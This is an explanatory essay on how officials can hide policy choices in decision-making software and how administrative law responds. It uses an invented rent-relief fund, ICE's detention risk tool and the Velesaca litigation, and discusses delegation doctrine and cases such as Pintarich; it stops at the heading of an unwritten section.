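# Using automated systems to launder human decisions, and how administrative law responds

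## What it means to launder a decision through an automated system

Governments and companies use automated systems, meaning any software that produces or shapes a decision, to grade visa applications, pick benefit claims for investigation and rate teachers. Someone has to choose which factors such a system uses, how much weight each gets and where the cutoffs are. Decision laundering means making such a choice through the system in a way that hides who made it and stops others from holding them to account. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has no doctrine by that name. Courts are now working out how far its older duties, which judges mostly developed with human officials in mind, apply to software.

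An invented case will serve as the running example. A city runs a fund that clears rent arrears for tenants facing eviction. Under the fund's statute, the housing director "may" pay a tenant in serious hardship. Thousands apply each year, so the director buys a scoring tool that rates every applicant from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of falling into arrears again and rejects anyone who scores 70 or more. In March, with money running out, the director could ask the council for more or announce that the fund will help fewer people, but either would meet opposition. Instead she lowers the threshold to 55, which takes a minute and needs nobody's approval, and refusals double. When tenants ring to ask why they were refused, staff tell them that the system refused them, which is true as far as the staff know.

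### The definition and its conditions

The idea comes from *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021), a book chapter that grew out of a 2019 journal article. The chapter uses the term "agency laundering", which is broader than decision laundering because it also covers the use of a committee or a subordinate instead of a computer. The term is an analogy with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illicit cash with an honest business's takings so that all of it looks clean. People can similarly obscure their responsibility by mixing their own actions with a process that looks neutral.

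The definition rests on a view of responsibility that the chapter develops from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain has role responsibility because the ship's safety is the captain's job, and causal responsibility because any explanation of the wreck must include the drinking. The captain also has capacity responsibility if the drinking did not come from an illness and the captain could know the relevant facts. Anyone with all three is morally responsible, which on this view means owing other people an account of one's reasons and intentions. Laundering is therefore a wrong separate from any harm the hidden choice does, and even a justifiable choice can be laundered.

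A person or body *a* launders its agency when five conditions all hold. Below, *a* is the housing director and the domain X is the award of rent grants.

1. *a* "is morally responsible with respect to some domain X". The director is. The statute names her, her change caused the new refusals, and she knew what it would do.
2. *a* "ensures that *b*", which can be a process, a person or an entity, "has some causal responsibility with respect to X". She meets this by letting the scoring tool reject applications. Any explanation of a refusal now has to mention the score.
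3. *a* ascribes "morally relevant qualities to *b*'s actions", openly or by implication; relevance, neutrality and reliability are the chapter's examples. Nobody at the city has to boast about the tool. Using it on people who face eviction already implies that it measures something that ought to count.
4. By way of conditions 2 and 3, *a* "obscures the scope of their causal responsibility with respect to X". Tenants learn that the system refused them. They do not learn that a score of 60 was good enough in February.
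5. As a result, *a* "fails to adequately account for events within X for which they are morally responsible". A tenant who asks why she lost hears about the system, when much of the true answer is that the director wanted to spend less without saying so.

Condition 5 is the most important one for telling laundering apart from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues show this with two department chairs at an imaginary university, each of whom wants to abolish a subject and hands the question to a committee that will certainly abolish it. One chair picks the members for their views, in order to tell the subject's defenders that the committee decided. The other believes that departments should govern themselves, and any full committee would have had the same majority. Only the first chair is laundering the decision. The second has to account only for setting up the committee, and did that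 openly. The housing director could have acted like the second chair by giving the council an estimate of the extra refusals and asking it to vote in public on a threshold of 55. The same tenants would have lost, but they would have known to challenge the council's choice of threshold.

The condition gives less certain results when applied to real institutions. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the Houston school district laundered its agency when it removed teachers based on scores from a statistical model. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of students' progress, which differs from a teacher's contribution to that progress, so the teachers got a faulty account of why they lost their jobs. Rubel and colleagues find no laundering by the Wisconsin courts in *Loomis*, where a judge sentenced a man after seeing a commercial risk score. The judge had pointed to other factors,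 and the state's supreme court held that such a score needs independent support.

The *Loomis* verdict seems generous. The chapter concedes that the judge may have been confabulating, offering his own reasons for a result the score had suggested. If so, the concealment was reversed, with a human explanation hiding the machine's role. A full and fluent explanation may still not give the real reasons for a decision, and condition 5 is only as reliable as people's ability to tell whether it does.

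Several related terms are narrower. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use "masking" for the deliberate use of data mining to hide an intent to discriminate. The housing director has no such intent, but she is still laundering a decision. "Bias laundering", which Rubel and colleagues trace to a 2016 talk by Maciej Cegłowski, concerns software that reproduces the prejudice in its data while appearing mathematically neutral. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a "responsibility gap" opens when a learning system becomes so unpredictable that nobody controls it enough to answer for it. Rubel and colleagues take no position on whether such gaps exist, but they point out that claiming one can itself be a way to launder a decision. If the director told the council that nobody could have foreseen what a complex model would do, she might be right about the model, but she would still be leaving out the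 threshold.

### Three cities with the same code

A refused tenant cannot tell laundering from two other things that end in the same phone call.

In a second city, nobody chose the result. The statute let the director consider each tenant's hardship, but the contractor who built the tool did not know that. The software went live with a flat threshold and no way to refer unusual cases to a person, so careless design removed the director's discretion in practice. Something like this happened in Australia. On 6 August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported on automatic decisions to cancel people's income support without considering their circumstances. The title of the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) describes the problem as a system that did not change when the law did. That is a serious failure, but the summary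 does not describe anyone who chose the result and used the system to hide that choice.

A third city automates a published rule. Its statute sets out a points table and gives a grant to every tenant who scores below 55 and to nobody else. Software that adds up the points hides nothing, because officials have no choice to make in individual cases and anyone can look up the table. Germany limits full automation to roughly this kind of case. Under section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, as published by the federal justice ministry (BMJ), an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only where a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (latitude in deciding whether the facts meet a loosely worded legal test). Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a provision on broadcasting fees, lets regional broadcasters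 issue fee notices by machine within the same limit.

Australian guidance makes a similar but less strict distinction. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which advises those who instruct the government's legislative drafters, a system needs express legislative authority before it makes an administrative decision, and the risk rises with the amount of human thought the decision requires. Its typical examples of riskier decisions are discretions and evaluative judgements.

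The line of code that makes the decision can be identical in all three cities: reject if the score is 55 or more. The cities differ in what the statute allows and in what officials knew and told people, so an auditor who had only the source code could not tell which city it came from.

### What a court examines

Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes, which the holder must exercise on the facts of each case. The word "may" in the rent-fund statute gives the director this power. Two tenants with the same score can be in very different circumstances, and the director has discretion so that someone can take those differences into account.

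Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose well. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the usual English grounds: a flaw in the procedure, a step outside the legal limits of the power, or a decision outside the range of reasonable responses, with a test of proportionality in some cases. A judge hearing a tenant's claim would therefore ask whether the director had the power to decide in this way and followed a proper procedure, not whether 55 is a sensible number. Lawyers call an act *ultra vires* if it exceeds the legal powers of the person or body that did it.

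Four duties matter most here. The person or body to whom the law gives a decision must make it themselves, and letting someone or something else make it is improper delegation unless the law allows it. A decision-maker with discretion must not fetter it, so she may adopt a policy but must stay open to making exceptions where they are warranted. A public body that decides by a rule must publish the rule where the law requires it, so that the people affected can find it. Where a duty to give reasons applies, the decision-maker must explain the decision well enough for the person affected and a court to test it.

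These duties vary in strength. English law has no general duty to give reasons, as Sales notes, but statutes impose one for some decisions and judges imply one for others, mainly where the decision resembles a court's or where fairness demands it. Publication duties differ by country. GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved* reports that Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, checked the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025. The OAIC treated the use of automated decision-making as "operational information", which agencies must publish under the Freedom of Information Act 1982. Its *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies list the decisions they automate, with examples, and publish their policies on when and how they automate them, including through tools as simple as calculators.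 A tenant could learn from such a list that a tool had scored her, but she might well not learn the threshold.

Intent matters a great deal to blame, but often not to legality. The housing director, who set out to avoid a conversation that tenants had a right to, is more to blame than the contractor in the second city, who was merely negligent. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether laundering has to be intentional, though they think their definition can cover the inadvertent kind. If the statute required someone to consider each tenant's hardship and nobody did, that is a legal error, and good faith does not cure it. This helps tenants, because an official's private intent is very hard to prove. The director's motives do matter legally if a tenant alleges an improper purpose, because public bodies must use their powers for proper purposes.

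### Exposing a choice and condemning it

None of these duties helps a tenant who does not know that the director moved the threshold. Before a court can undo a laundered decision, someone has to discover the choice and, separately, a rule has to make it unlawful. In the rent fund, a housing charity might notice that refusals had doubled and ask for the tool's change log under a freedom-of-information law. The log would show that the director made a choice, but whether she broke the law would depend on the statute and on whether anyone could still get an exception. If the threshold was an unlawful fetter, it was already unlawful in March, before anybody suspected it.

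In real cases, too, revealing how officials used a tool is different from establishing that they acted unlawfully. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that freedom-of-information results first made public the method behind a US immigration detention tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases fell by about half once the agency stopped the tool from ever recommending release. Neither finding by itself makes the tool unlawful. When US officials used ChatGPT in cancelling humanities grants, documents and depositions from the lawsuit revealed the process, according to ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs. The judge ruled against the cancellations on constitutional grounds and for lack of statutory authority (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

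A claimant in English judicial review has weaker tools for obtaining evidence. Sales describes a procedure that ordinarily involves no oral evidence and no order to disclose documents. Courts have generally refused requests to look behind a public body's evidence unless the claimant already has material suggesting that it is inaccurate. They rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires the public body to explain all the relevant facts, including those that hurt its case. This is a weakness when decisions are laundered, because the claimant needs some sign of the hidden choice to bring an arguable claim, and normally has at most three months to bring it. Sales suggests that the duty of candour should apply before a claim begins when an automated system made the decision, and that judges should extend the time limit more readily. These are one judge's suggestions in a lecture and do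 not bind any court.

The four duties also differ in how much information they produce. The duty to decide personally and the duty not to fetter discretion give a court grounds to condemn a decision, but they don't require disclosure, and a claimant has to know something about how the system works before she can invoke either. The duties to publish and to give reasons can do both, because a city that owes them breaks the law if it doesn't disclose something about its rule. How much it must disclose depends on what the duty covers. For example, "Your score was 60 and the threshold is 55" is an accurate reason for a refusal, but it wouldn't tell a tenant that someone had moved the threshold, or why.

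## How a policy choice is hidden in software

The housing director put her choice in a threshold. She had other places to put it, and some of them are harder to notice because they leave every tenant's score and the cutoff as they were. A choice can enter a system like hers through:

1. The list of possible outputs. Suppose the tool can answer "pay", "reject" or "refer to an officer". If the director deletes "pay", no tenant can get a favourable answer from it, however low the score.
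2. The thresholds at which one output gives way to another.
3. The weights, meaning the points that each fact about a tenant adds or takes away. Doubling the points for a past eviction notice works much like lowering the threshold, but only for some tenants.
4. The routing of cases to people. If the tool sends fewer files to officers, fewer tenants reach anybody who can use the discretion.
5. The default, or what happens when nobody steps in. A refusal that stands unless an officer writes a justification will probably stand more often than one that an officer has to sign.
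6. The wording of an instruction, where the tool runs on a language model and one sentence in its system instruction can tilt every case.

Between 2012 and 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its detention software, the Risk Classification Assessment, at each of the first five points. Officers use the software when deciding whether to hold someone during deportation proceedings. Its early scoring rules are public because Evans, Koulish and their colleagues sued for them, so anyone can follow the changes number by number.

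### How the tool scored people

Congress requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with certain convictions. For the others, the immigration statute says that the government "may" detain them or release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or on conditional parole. The regulations let an officer release anyone who shows that they would not endanger people or property and would probably attend later hearings. Officers therefore have the same kind of power as the housing director, and the tool was supposed to help them use it.

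The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, developed the tool in 2011, tested it in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and had it running nationwide by the end of January 2013. Officials promised that it would make detention more uniform and transparent, and advocates for immigrants hoped it would also make detention less common.

An assessment has four parts. The officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, a pregnancy or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether detention is mandatory. The third part is a public safety score, based mostly on criminal records. In the original version, an offence scored 2, 4, 6 or 7 points depending on its severity, and old convictions generally counted for less. An arrest for drink-driving or domestic violence scored 7 even without a conviction. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk,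 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high.

The last part, a flight-risk score, added 2 points for having no stable address and 5 for three or more earlier "voluntary returns". It subtracted 1 point for living with close family and 2 for having an American spouse or child. A score of −5 or less meant low risk, −4 to 1 medium and 2 or more high. Few people had enough ties to reach −5.

The software turned the two risk levels into one of four recommendations: release, detention with bond, detention without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which amounted to no recommendation. It also calculated the bond as $1,000 times the sum of the two scores.

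A supervisor made the final decision in every case. Supervisors had to write down their reasons for departing from a recommendation, but they could accept one without looking at the factors behind it. The software's recommendation was therefore the default. "Supervisor to determine" was the only output that let a supervisor choose freely without extra paperwork.

### The versions of 2012, 2014 and 2015

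Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the rules in the records, with major changes in January 2014 and February 2015. The table shows what the tool recommended for people who were not subject to mandatory detention. "Bond" means detention with a bond, and "detain" means detention without one.

| Public safety risk | Flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
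| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

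In the 2012 version, none of the nine combinations led to detention without bond. By February 2015, five of them did, and the tool no longer recommended bond. People in those five groups were still legally eligible for bond, and a supervisor could override the tool and set it. Otherwise, the detainee had to ask an immigration judge for bond, often after waiting for weeks. Judges had refused bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001.

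The table doesn't show that ICE was also changing who counted as low, medium or high risk. In 2013, two recent traffic offences, at 2 points each, put someone in the low group for public safety risk. In January 2014 ICE cut the maximum score for low risk from 4 points to 3, so the same two offences now meant medium risk. A year later ICE stopped giving points for most traffic offences, which put the driver back in the low group. Changes to thresholds and weights can thus offset each other, so someone who knew only one of them could not tell whether the tool had become harsher.

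The flight-risk score changed the most. In November 2014 President Obama announced new deportation priorities, which included people who had recently crossed the border. ICE wrote these priorities into the tool in February 2015 by giving 14 points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014. It also reduced the credit for family ties and stopped counting other factors, including having a lawyer, a work permit or even a history of absconding.

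A hypothetical man with no criminal record crossed the border in March 2014 and has lived at one address with his American wife ever since. In January 2015, the tool would have scored him −9, with −3 each for living with family, having a settled address and having an American spouse. It would have rated him a low flight risk and recommended release. In March 2015, it would have scored him 14 − 3 = 11, rated him a high flight risk and left the decision to a supervisor. The supervisor's review screen would have shown "high" next to flight risk, although the man was no more likely to flee than in January.

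ICE kept the same label on the screen while changing what it measured, so the change was hard to see even for ICE's own supervisors. Evans and Koulish describe the result as enforcement goals masquerading as risk, which seems right for the 2015 flight-risk score. When the researchers asked for the data behind the risk factors, their weights and the later changes, DHS gave them nothing that showed where the scores came from, though new arrivals may well abscond more often than settled residents.

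Their wider claim, that ICE manipulated the tool towards detention from early on, needs more qualification, because some changes were lenient. In 2014 ICE changed the tool to recommend release for people with low public safety risk and medium flight risk, and halved the points for petty larceny. It wanted supervisors to override the tool less often, so it moved the recommendations closer to what supervisors were already doing. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, also found that policy preferences had shaped edits to the algorithm. Fitting software to existing practice is not sinister in itself, but it meant that ICE was presenting its officers' habits as measurements of risk.

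The tool also contained what looks like an ordinary legal mistake. It treated detention as mandatory for people facing removal on charges related to domestic violence or protection orders, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention statute. ICE then told these people in its paperwork that no judge could review their detention. This resembles the case of the careless contractor in the second city, and there is no sign that anyone intended it.

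### What happened when ICE removed release

On 5 June 2017, a few months into the Trump administration, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The bond option was already gone, so the tool could now recommend only detention without bond or a decision by a supervisor. ICE also changed the rules for referring cases to supervisors, and the tool began doing so two-thirds less often. At the same time, ICE changed the flight-risk scores. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

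Reuters reported in 2018 that the detention rate for people with no criminal history had tripled after the change. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the software, because the new administration was also arresting more people and different people. Hausman addressed this problem with regression discontinuity in time, a method that estimates the trends in releases before and after the change and measures the gap between the two trend lines on that day. Gradual changes, such as a slow shift in whom ICE arrests, bend the lines but do not produce a sudden gap. Any such design is vulnerable to something else changing on the same day. If ICE had sent field offices a stern memo along with the update, the estimate of the software's effect would include the memo's effect.

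The chance of release, either outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The override rates help explain the drop. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of release recommendations but almost no detention recommendations. After the change, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool now recommended detention for many people whom the old version would have referred to a supervisor or recommended for release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release against the tool's recommendation.

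Removing a recommendation that officers mostly ignored could still halve the number of releases. If officers almost never released anyone whom the tool recommended detaining, nearly all releases must have come from the other groups. The update moved most of the people in those groups into the detention group.

ICE officers almost never override the tool's recommendation to detain, and Hausman knows of no other setting where this happens. In one study of criminal bail, judges overrode more than half of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations. Hausman suggests that the difference might arise because ICE officers are less independent than judges and answer to supervisors. If so, officers may treat the tool's recommendation partly as an order from their supervisors, and the result is weaker evidence of how far people trust machines in general.

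The study cannot show how much of the drop came from the new flight-risk scores and how much from the missing release option. Its data included no demographic information, so it also cannot show whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others.

Far larger figures appear in the litigation over ICE's New York office. Lawyers for detainees alleged that about 47% of people the tool rated low risk won release before June 2017, compared with about 3% afterwards. A sworn declaration by Hausman, then a doctoral student and the plaintiffs' expert, gives the counts. Up to 5 June 2017, ICE released 348 of the 874 people rated low for both flight risk and danger, and set a bond for 61. Between then and September 2019, it released 9 of 322 such people and set a bond for 3. Among everyone the New York office assessed, the share released or given a bond fell from about 29% to under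 2%.

The New York figures and the national estimate measure different things. The 47% covers only people in the lowest risk group, while Hausman's later article covers decisions at every risk level nationwide. The New York "before" figure also averages more than four years, two of which came before ICE removed the bond recommendation, whereas the article measures a jump on a single date. ICE also kept changing the scores, so the meaning of "low risk" changed over time.

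The New York drop reflects other changes in that office as well as the software update. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) analysed 33,413 New York cases and found that officers began departing from the tool's release recommendations in February 2017, four months before the update. The update therefore partly formalised what New York officers had already started doing. The national fall from 10% to 5% is the best estimate of the software change's own effect, while the New York figures are better evidence that an office had stopped assessing people individually. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone nationwide without bond, regardless of risk level.

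### Velesaca v. Decker

The New York figures became public through two rounds of records requests. Koulish and a colleague first asked for the tool's results in the two pilot offices, and DHS released summaries that did not show how the scoring worked. In 2014 a larger group, including Evans, asked for the scoring rules. DHS replied that it had "no records responsive" to the request, although it had described the tool to Congress. The group sued and settled on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office, but the two sides continued to dispute what DHS had to produce. The records showed the changes of 2014 and 2015, but the settlement came too early to cover the removal of release.

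Reuters revealed that change in June 2018 and quoted ICE's spokesman, Matthew Bourke, confirming it. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) then sued for data, and its filing in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report of Bourke's statement. Hausman used the data from that case to produce the New York counts. The data showed what was happening to the people the tool rated as low risk, which the press reports had not shown.

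On 28 February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, filed *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleging that ICE's New York office had an unannounced "No-Release Policy" of detaining virtually everyone it arrested. Jose Velesaca, from Ecuador, had two drink-driving convictions. Abraham Uzategui, from Peru, who joined the case in March, had overstayed a visitor's visa and faced a charge of petty larceny. ICE was holding both men without bond.

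ICE answered that there was no such policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, swore that officers looked at each person individually. He said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year were of people with convictions or pending charges, and that more people were failing to appear for hearings after release. This might explain a high detention rate overall, but it doesn't explain well why ICE detained without bond 96% of the people its own tool rated as a low risk both of flight and to public safety.

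Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020 and published his full reasons on 4 May. The grounds in NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) included a breach of the immigration statute and its regulations, arbitrary decision-making and a failure to consult the public. As Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, sets out the law, the main arguments run as follows:

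- The statute says that the government "may" detain or release. The Supreme Court has read similar wording to require some individual assessment, although it has also allowed agencies to use reasonable presumptions and general rules.
- Under the *Accardi* doctrine, named after a 1954 Supreme Court case, an agency has to follow its own regulations even when the decision is discretionary. ICE's regulations ask an officer to consider whether this person is dangerous or likely to abscond.
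- Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how US federal agencies act, an agency may change its policy if it gives reasons for the change. It may not drop the old policy silently.
- The same Act requires an agency to give notice and invite comments before it makes a rule that changes people's legal position.

The plaintiffs also relied on the Rehabilitation Act, which protects people with disabilities, and on the constitutional right to due process.

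Hellerstein thought the case depended on a narrow question of fact, whether the policy existed. Nobody had produced a document announcing one, but US courts can infer a policy from a pattern of decisions. He cited a case in which two ICE offices had refused parole to every asylum seeker over eight months. He found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed.

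The case has limits as a precedent on software. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which requires only a likelihood of success, so it did not finally decide that the no-release policy existed. ICE never argued that such a policy would be lawful, so the judge did not have to decide how far an agency may restrict discretion by changing a tool. The plaintiffs challenged what the New York officers did and used the 2015 and 2017 changes to the tool as background. If the officers had overridden the tool often enough to keep releasing low-risk people, this claim would have failed even with the release option removed.

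The remedy had a similar gap. Hellerstein's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020) barred the New York office from treating people more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017, the day after the software changed. It did not mention the software or require ICE to restore the release recommendation. It also excluded anyone whose bond application an immigration judge had already heard, including Velesaca, who had been refused bond on 4 March because of his drink-driving record.

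Arguments about compliance began within weeks, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Velesaca v. Decker*. The plaintiffs asked what ICE was doing to comply, and the government asked the court to clarify or amend the injunction. Hellerstein refused on 15 May, saying the injunction needed no clarification. He ordered ICE to report every week and to make new decisions by 5 June for everyone it had held under the discretionary power on 10 April, except those an immigration judge had already assessed. The government appealed in July and withdrew the appeal in October. In September the court let the plaintiffs question a witness about the training ICE staff had received on the injunction.

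In December 2020 the plaintiffs moved to enforce the injunction, and ICE opposed the motion. The court sent the parties to a magistrate judge for settlement talks, and they met several times in the summer and autumn of 2021. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records no ruling on the motion and no settlement terms, and it lists the case as ongoing.

### How far ICE hid the change

When reporters asked, about a year after the change, ICE's spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed release from the tool's recommendations. Someone detained in July 2017 had no practical way to find out about the change. Detainees, their lawyers, and the immigration judges who review detention do not get the tool's results.

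ICE was also slow to release documents. In August 2018 a BuzzFeed News journalist requested those produced while the tool was being modified, and the final response from ICE (2018) is dated 18 December. The public took longer to learn about the removal of bond. ICE emailed its field office directors about the 2015 scoring changes, and outsiders got the details only through the records lawsuit. The Obama administration had publicly announced its deportation priorities, but not that ICE would score them as flight risk.

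ICE's statements after the change became public matter more for whether this was decision laundering. Bourke added that ICE staff could override the tool. Government lawyers made much the same point in *Velesaca*, arguing that a supervisor made the final decision after using it. Both statements were true, but officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, so the power to override does little to explain why people stayed in custody.

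In the rent fund, staff blame the system for a choice that the director made. ICE pointed to the individual judgement of its officers, although management had changed what nearly all of them saw on the screen. This still looks like laundering under Rubel and colleagues' definition, at least until the Reuters report. ICE was responsible for detention, it gave the tool a causal role and called this risk assessment, and the people it detained got no account of the change. After June 2018 the definition fits the software less well, because ICE had admitted what it did. It still fits the New York office, which went on denying that it had a policy. Other countries have also had disputes over unpublished policies, some of which involved no software.

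### The tool in recent years

In June 2024 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, reported that ICE was using the tool unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that ICE skipped the assessment for 79,977 of the 244,376 people it detained in the 2023 fiscal year, or 33%. The New York and Newark offices completed every assessment, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in Houston said each office could "do things their way".

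The tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and ICE released 3% of them. About 338,000 detainees had an assessment in those years. The two counts may cover slightly different groups, but they suggest that the tool was still recommending detention almost every time. The inspector general worried that ICE might be releasing dangerous people, the opposite of the complaint in *Velesaca*. In a sample of 266 releases against the tool's recommendation, 71% lacked a sufficient written justification. Nobody had to justify detaining a person when the tool recommended it, so pressure to fix the paperwork would fall mainly on officers who release people.

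It is unclear how much ICE relies on the tool in 2026. In 2024, ICE agreed to write a formal policy on when officers must run an assessment and how they should explain departures from it. The inspector general also told ICE to put an office in charge of the tool. The previous one had disbanded in January 2017 and ICE had never replaced it, so no office was responsible for overseeing the tool when ICE removed the release recommendation that June.

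## Who made the decision in law

The government had good reason to insist in *Velesaca* that supervisors, not ICE's tool, made the final decisions. When a statute gives a power to a particular person, normally only that person may use it, so if ICE had conceded that software was deciding, it would have needed a law allowing it.

Sales explains the rule against improper delegation in terms of accountability. When somebody else decides, the person whom the legislature chose can "shuffle off" their responsibility. Two older cases he cites show how strict the rule is. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a licensing authority had told a cinema to show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors. The Board had no legal power over cinemas, so the authority could not hand it the decision. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager suspended some dockers although the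 power to discipline them belonged to a local board. The suspensions were void, whether or not the dockers deserved them.

A tenant refused by the rent fund could argue that the tool made a decision that belonged to the housing director. The director might answer that she made it herself in March, when she set the threshold at 55. But that would mean she decided thousands of cases before seeing them, which comes close to admitting that she fettered her discretion.

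### Officials and advisers

English law has a large exception for ministers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a food factory complained that an official had requisitioned it without the minister considering the matter. The Court of Appeal ruled against them. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, and that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own rather than a delegated one, so the minister answers to Parliament for it.

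Courts do not apply the doctrine where they think Parliament intended the minister to decide personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider it himself.

Sales warns against assuming that *Carltona* extends to software. Lord Greene's point about volume applies to software at least as well as to civil servants, but his constitutional point is harder to apply. A minister can choose capable officials, ask them how they assessed a case and discipline them if they handle it badly. A minister can still answer to Parliament for a computer system, so the analogy has some force. However, the doctrine treats one person's decision as another's, and it is doubtful whether a scoring tool makes what the law would call a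 decision.

Another possible argument is that software is just equipment, like a calculator, so an official who uses it has delegated nothing. This seems right for the third city, where the tool adds up points under a published table. It is harder to accept where the statute calls for judgement and no person exercises any.

Express powers to delegate may not cover automated systems. Under section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, an English council can delegate its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, and a scoring tool is none of these. Sales argues more generally that permission to delegate to a human does not necessarily extend to an automated system, because legislators have very often not thought about automation, even in modern statutes.

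Decision-makers may also take advice, as long as the adviser does not dictate the result. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Sales sees little difficulty with AI that assists a person who is actively deciding. Where people only supervise the system as a whole, or have no part in individual cases, he thinks a public body must first ask whether it has the power to decide this way at all.

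Whether a recommendation is advice or dictation depends in practice on what the person receiving it does with it. ICE's officers were free to reject a recommendation to detain, but almost never did.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody meant

Treating a computer's output as an official's decision also assumes that the output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australian judges disagreed about whether it was.

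Pintarich owed the Australian tax office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014 an officer keyed details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by the end of January and described this figure as including interest. Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office then pursued him for the interest. The officer had not meant to waive it and had not checked the letter before it went out.

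Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the interest and that the tax office could not go back on it. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court disagreed. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody at the tax office had reached. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

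Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how agencies make decisions, and noted that Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He reasoned that an authorised officer had started the process and that any sensible reader would have taken the letter for a decision. Kerr also worried that agencies could now disown what they had told people by citing an official's unstated reservations.

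His worry seems well founded. The majority regarded the facts as unusual, but their test, applied literally, means that a fully automated refusal is never a decision unless a statute makes it one. If the tool refused a tenant, she would have no decision to overturn, though she could ask a court to make the director decide her application, which would still be pending. A tenant it approved would be worse off, because the city could later say that nobody had agreed to pay her. The test also favours the agency, which can ask its officers what they were thinking, while the citizen has only the letter as evidence.

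Sales says English courts will have to face the same question, and he cites an Australian judge's essay on it. He does not say how they should answer it.

### Statutes that adopt a computer's output

Legislatures can settle who made a decision by deeming, which means instructing courts to treat one thing as if it were another. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the department head arrange for computer programs under their control to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Australia's Migration Act has a similar provision for the immigration minister. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

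In *Khan Properties* (2017), a British tax tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty because the statute required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority use a computer to do what tax legislation assigns to an officer. The change also applies retrospectively.

A deeming provision gives the citizen someone to hold responsible and rules out the argument that nobody decided anything. It would have helped Pintarich. But it does not satisfy a statute's requirement that the decision-maker consider the case. If the rent fund had such a provision, the director would be the legal author of every refusal, and she would still have to explain why she had not considered a particular tenant's hardship. The income support cancellations that Australia's Ombudsman criticised in 2025 happened under social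 security legislation that already contained a deeming provision, section 6A.

The control requirement may also become harder to meet. A department head clearly controls a formula if nobody else can change its threshold, but it is less clear that she controls a language model that a supplier retrains every few months.

### The humanities grants

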